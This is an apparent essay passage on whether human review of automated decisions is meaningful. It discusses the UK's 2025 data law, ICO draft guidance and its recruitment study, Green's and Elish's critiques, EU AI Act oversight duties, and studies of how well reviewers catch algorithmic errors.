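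The planted cases should be fictitious, so that no tenant loses money because of the test. Staff who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. That is an advantage if the city plants mistakes all year, but a test that runs for one announced week would overstate how carefully staff usually check.

Time spent per case can disprove a claim of careful review. A caseworker who gets through 300 cases in six hours spends an average of 72 seconds on each. If a file takes five minutes to read, the caseworker can't have read most of them in full. More time per case doesn't prove the claim, because a caseworker who spent ten minutes on a file may still have accepted the recommendation without question.

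*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests several other checks. An organization can measure how many planted faults its reviewers catch without the machine's help, which shows whether they still have the skill. It can audit its records to see whether reviewers had the evidence in front of them when they decided. It can also have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and count how often the two differ. This last check would have suited Austria's job advisers, and a random sample of cases would be enough.

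### The UK's new law

Since February 5, 2026, UK law has defined an automated decision by the quality of human involvement in it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles.

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person or predict what they will do.
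- Article 22B prohibits significant automated decisions that use sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets other narrow conditions.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organization must inform the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.
- Article 22D lets a government minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

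The UK has replaced its old prohibition with what its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, calls "a right of challenge with safeguards" in its *Introduction* to a study of recruitment. An organization that doesn't use sensitive data can now automate significant decisions on almost any of the GDPR's usual legal grounds.

The prohibition still applies in the EU. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had poor reviews. Uber has appealed the fine. In the UK, a company could now probably deactivate accounts this way if it had a legal ground, provided the required safeguards and used no sensitive data.

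A British company therefore has less to gain than a French one from claiming that a person makes its decisions, but meaningful human involvement still frees it from the duties in Article 22C.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process doesn't include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This standard is close to the second claim on its own, so a "reject" button that nobody ever presses could be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated.

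### What the regulator means by "meaningful"

On March 31, 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

- reviews the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- is able to influence the outcome;
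- has the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before the organization applies it to the person. Spot checks aren't enough, because if the housing office reads 50 files out of 1,000, the other 950 tenants have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement.

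Most of these criteria concern the first three claims. "Actual impact" comes closest to the fourth, but the draft includes no measure of it. An employer could meet the other criteria on paper without knowing whether its reviewers ever catch a mistake.

One of the draft's examples shows how little human review may be needed. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. A manager who looks only at the system's records might notice that it had counted wrongly, but wouldn't find out that the clock was fast or that the employee had permission to come in late.

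The draft distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, a review that a person can request after an automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organizations to monitor these reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. A low rate of changes is as hard to interpret as a low override rate.

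The final guidance doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The consultation closed on May 29, and the schedule on the ICO's *Technology* page gives the publication date only as "Winter 2026". On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The regulator had a new name by then, which the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced on September 30.

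The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that such a code carries more weight because the regulator takes it into account when enforcing the law.

### Employers who thought their tools only advised

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of how employers use automated hiring tools, on the same day as the draft. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to be using these tools. It held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with the other 21, reviewing documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments. Some employers also demonstrated their software.

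Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions probably didn't apply to them. The regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 were likely making such decisions. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

The ICO's *Key findings* from the study suggest how employers could get this wrong. Employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, to score applications or personality tests before anyone met the candidates. In one example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At five minutes each, a recruiter would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them all. Employers buy the software to avoid this work, but somebody would still have to do much of it to give every rejection meaningful human involvement. The ICO noticed this tension most in rejections.

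A company like this could truthfully say that a person interviewed everyone it hired. But if the software eliminated 9,000 applicants before the interviews, there was no human in the loop for those applicants.

Not every automatic rejection counts as a decision under the regulator's approach. Many employers ask whether applicants have the legal right to work in the UK and automatically reject anyone who answers no. The regulator says this screening only applies a fixed rule that a person has already set, without evaluating the applicant. A cut-off on a personality score is also a fixed rule, but the score comes from evaluating the applicant, so rejecting anyone below the cut-off presumably counts as a decision.

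The regulator picked employers that seemed likely to use these tools, partly from case studies on vendors' websites, so 16 out of 37 isn't an estimate for British employers in general. It relied on voluntary discussions and documents, not an audit, and didn't study what happened to applicants. It says that employers lacked the required safeguards because they didn't believe they were making automated decisions, but it doesn't report how many of the 16 had thought the rules didn't apply.

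The findings cast doubt on surveys in which organizations describe their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. In another survey, 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. The assessment suggests this share is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But it also says that many organizations classify their systems as "decision support", and the recruitment study found that such classifications can be wrong.

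### Green's case against relying on reviewers

A stricter test of human involvement would help only if people can do what it requires. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that they mostly can't. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

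Green argues that policymakers allow agencies to use an algorithm that might be inaccurate or unfair on the condition that a person can correct it. But research finds that people often follow bad advice, reject good advice and can't reliably tell which is which, so the condition provides much less protection than intended. Green adds that it also makes the algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the result when something goes wrong.

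In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court used the kind of reasoning that Green criticizes. The court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as the score wasn't the determining factor and came with written warnings about the tool's limits. Those conditions protect a defendant only if judges can work out how much to discount the score, even though the vendor keeps its calculation secret.

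*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but on average still did much worse than the algorithm alone. It also reports that judges frequently override recommendations, so blind obedience often isn't the problem in court. In one study of sentencing, an offender's race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, so overrides can introduce bias as well as correct it.

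Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove people and let the software decide. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead, but this review could become a formality if the agency writes a long document that few people read.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how an employee who operates a technology can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

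One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasized the mistakes of the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

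Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that the automation had also given them few chances to practice manual flying, and that describing the crash as pilot error hides this.

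A caseworker with 72 seconds per file is in a similar position. If a tenant wrongly loses her home, the records will show that the caseworker clicked "approve", but they may not show that the city set the workload or that the vendor knew about the fault. The bank-loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that outsiders would readily blame the caseworker.

### Can better design make oversight work?

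Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and reply that an agency can give its reviewers time, information and support. Austria's employment service provided some of these, at least on paper. On this view, Green's evidence shows that badly designed review jobs fail, not that human review fails in general.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

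These duties differ from the other legal tests in which of the four claims they cover:

| Legal test | May override | Able to judge | Does change outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK intelligence services | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| UK GDPR, under the draft guidance | Yes | Yes | "Actual impact", with no measure |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Not required |

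The AI Act covers the third claim in detail, but a company could meet both duties without showing that its reviewers catch errors. A warning about automation bias may not prevent it. The duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Article 14 adds a stronger safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

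*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether people notice when a face recognition algorithm has wrongly matched photos of two different people. With the algorithm at its strictest setting, untrained reviewers caught about 80% of the false matches.

It also matters how many correct matches the reviewers rejected. The study reports a sensitivity, or *d′*, of about 1. Sensitivity measures how well reviewers tell false matches from true ones, regardless of how suspicious they are in general, and a score of 0 means they are guessing. Under the standard formula, a reviewer with a *d′* of 1 who catches 80% of false matches also rejects about 44% of true ones.

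Suppose the algorithm produces 1,000 matches and 10 are false. These reviewers would catch 8 of the false matches but also reject about 436 of the 990 true ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a rejection leads to. If it only means that an officer looks for more evidence, the 436 unnecessary rejections may be justified if they spare eight innocent people an arrest. At an airport gate, that many rejections would cause long lines.

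The same figures can be used to estimate the effect of a second reviewer. If two such people judged independently and both had to confirm a match, they would confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also only about 31% of the true ones. Their judgments wouldn't be fully independent, because two faces that look alike to one person probably look alike to another. The AI Act requires competent reviewers, who should do better than untrained ones.

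The study found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches but made the rest harder for people to detect. Improving the algorithm can therefore make its human reviewer less effective, presumably because the obvious mistakes disappear first. Reviewers also caught false matches at different rates for different algorithms, even when the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only error rates could therefore overlook the algorithm whose mistakes are easier for people to catch.

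AI assistance can also help people review more accurately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court filings in debt cases where the debtor hasn't responded, so the court may rule for the creditor by default. An AI assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6%, which implies an increase from about 88% to about 94%. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt balance and 48% fewer when checking the debtor's address, and they generally worked faster.

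These reviewers used an AI to look for mistakes in creditors' filings rather than in the AI's own output. But the result supports one part of the case for better design, since reviewers who can go straight to the evidence have a better chance of judging it in the time available. The reminders in Liu and Wu's experiment improved doctors' diagnoses and helped people decide when to change their minds, without giving them more authority.

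Much less research looks at people checking algorithmic output in their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. A housing office could add to the very small body of evidence by planting wrong recommendations in its caseworkers' queue and publishing how many they caught.
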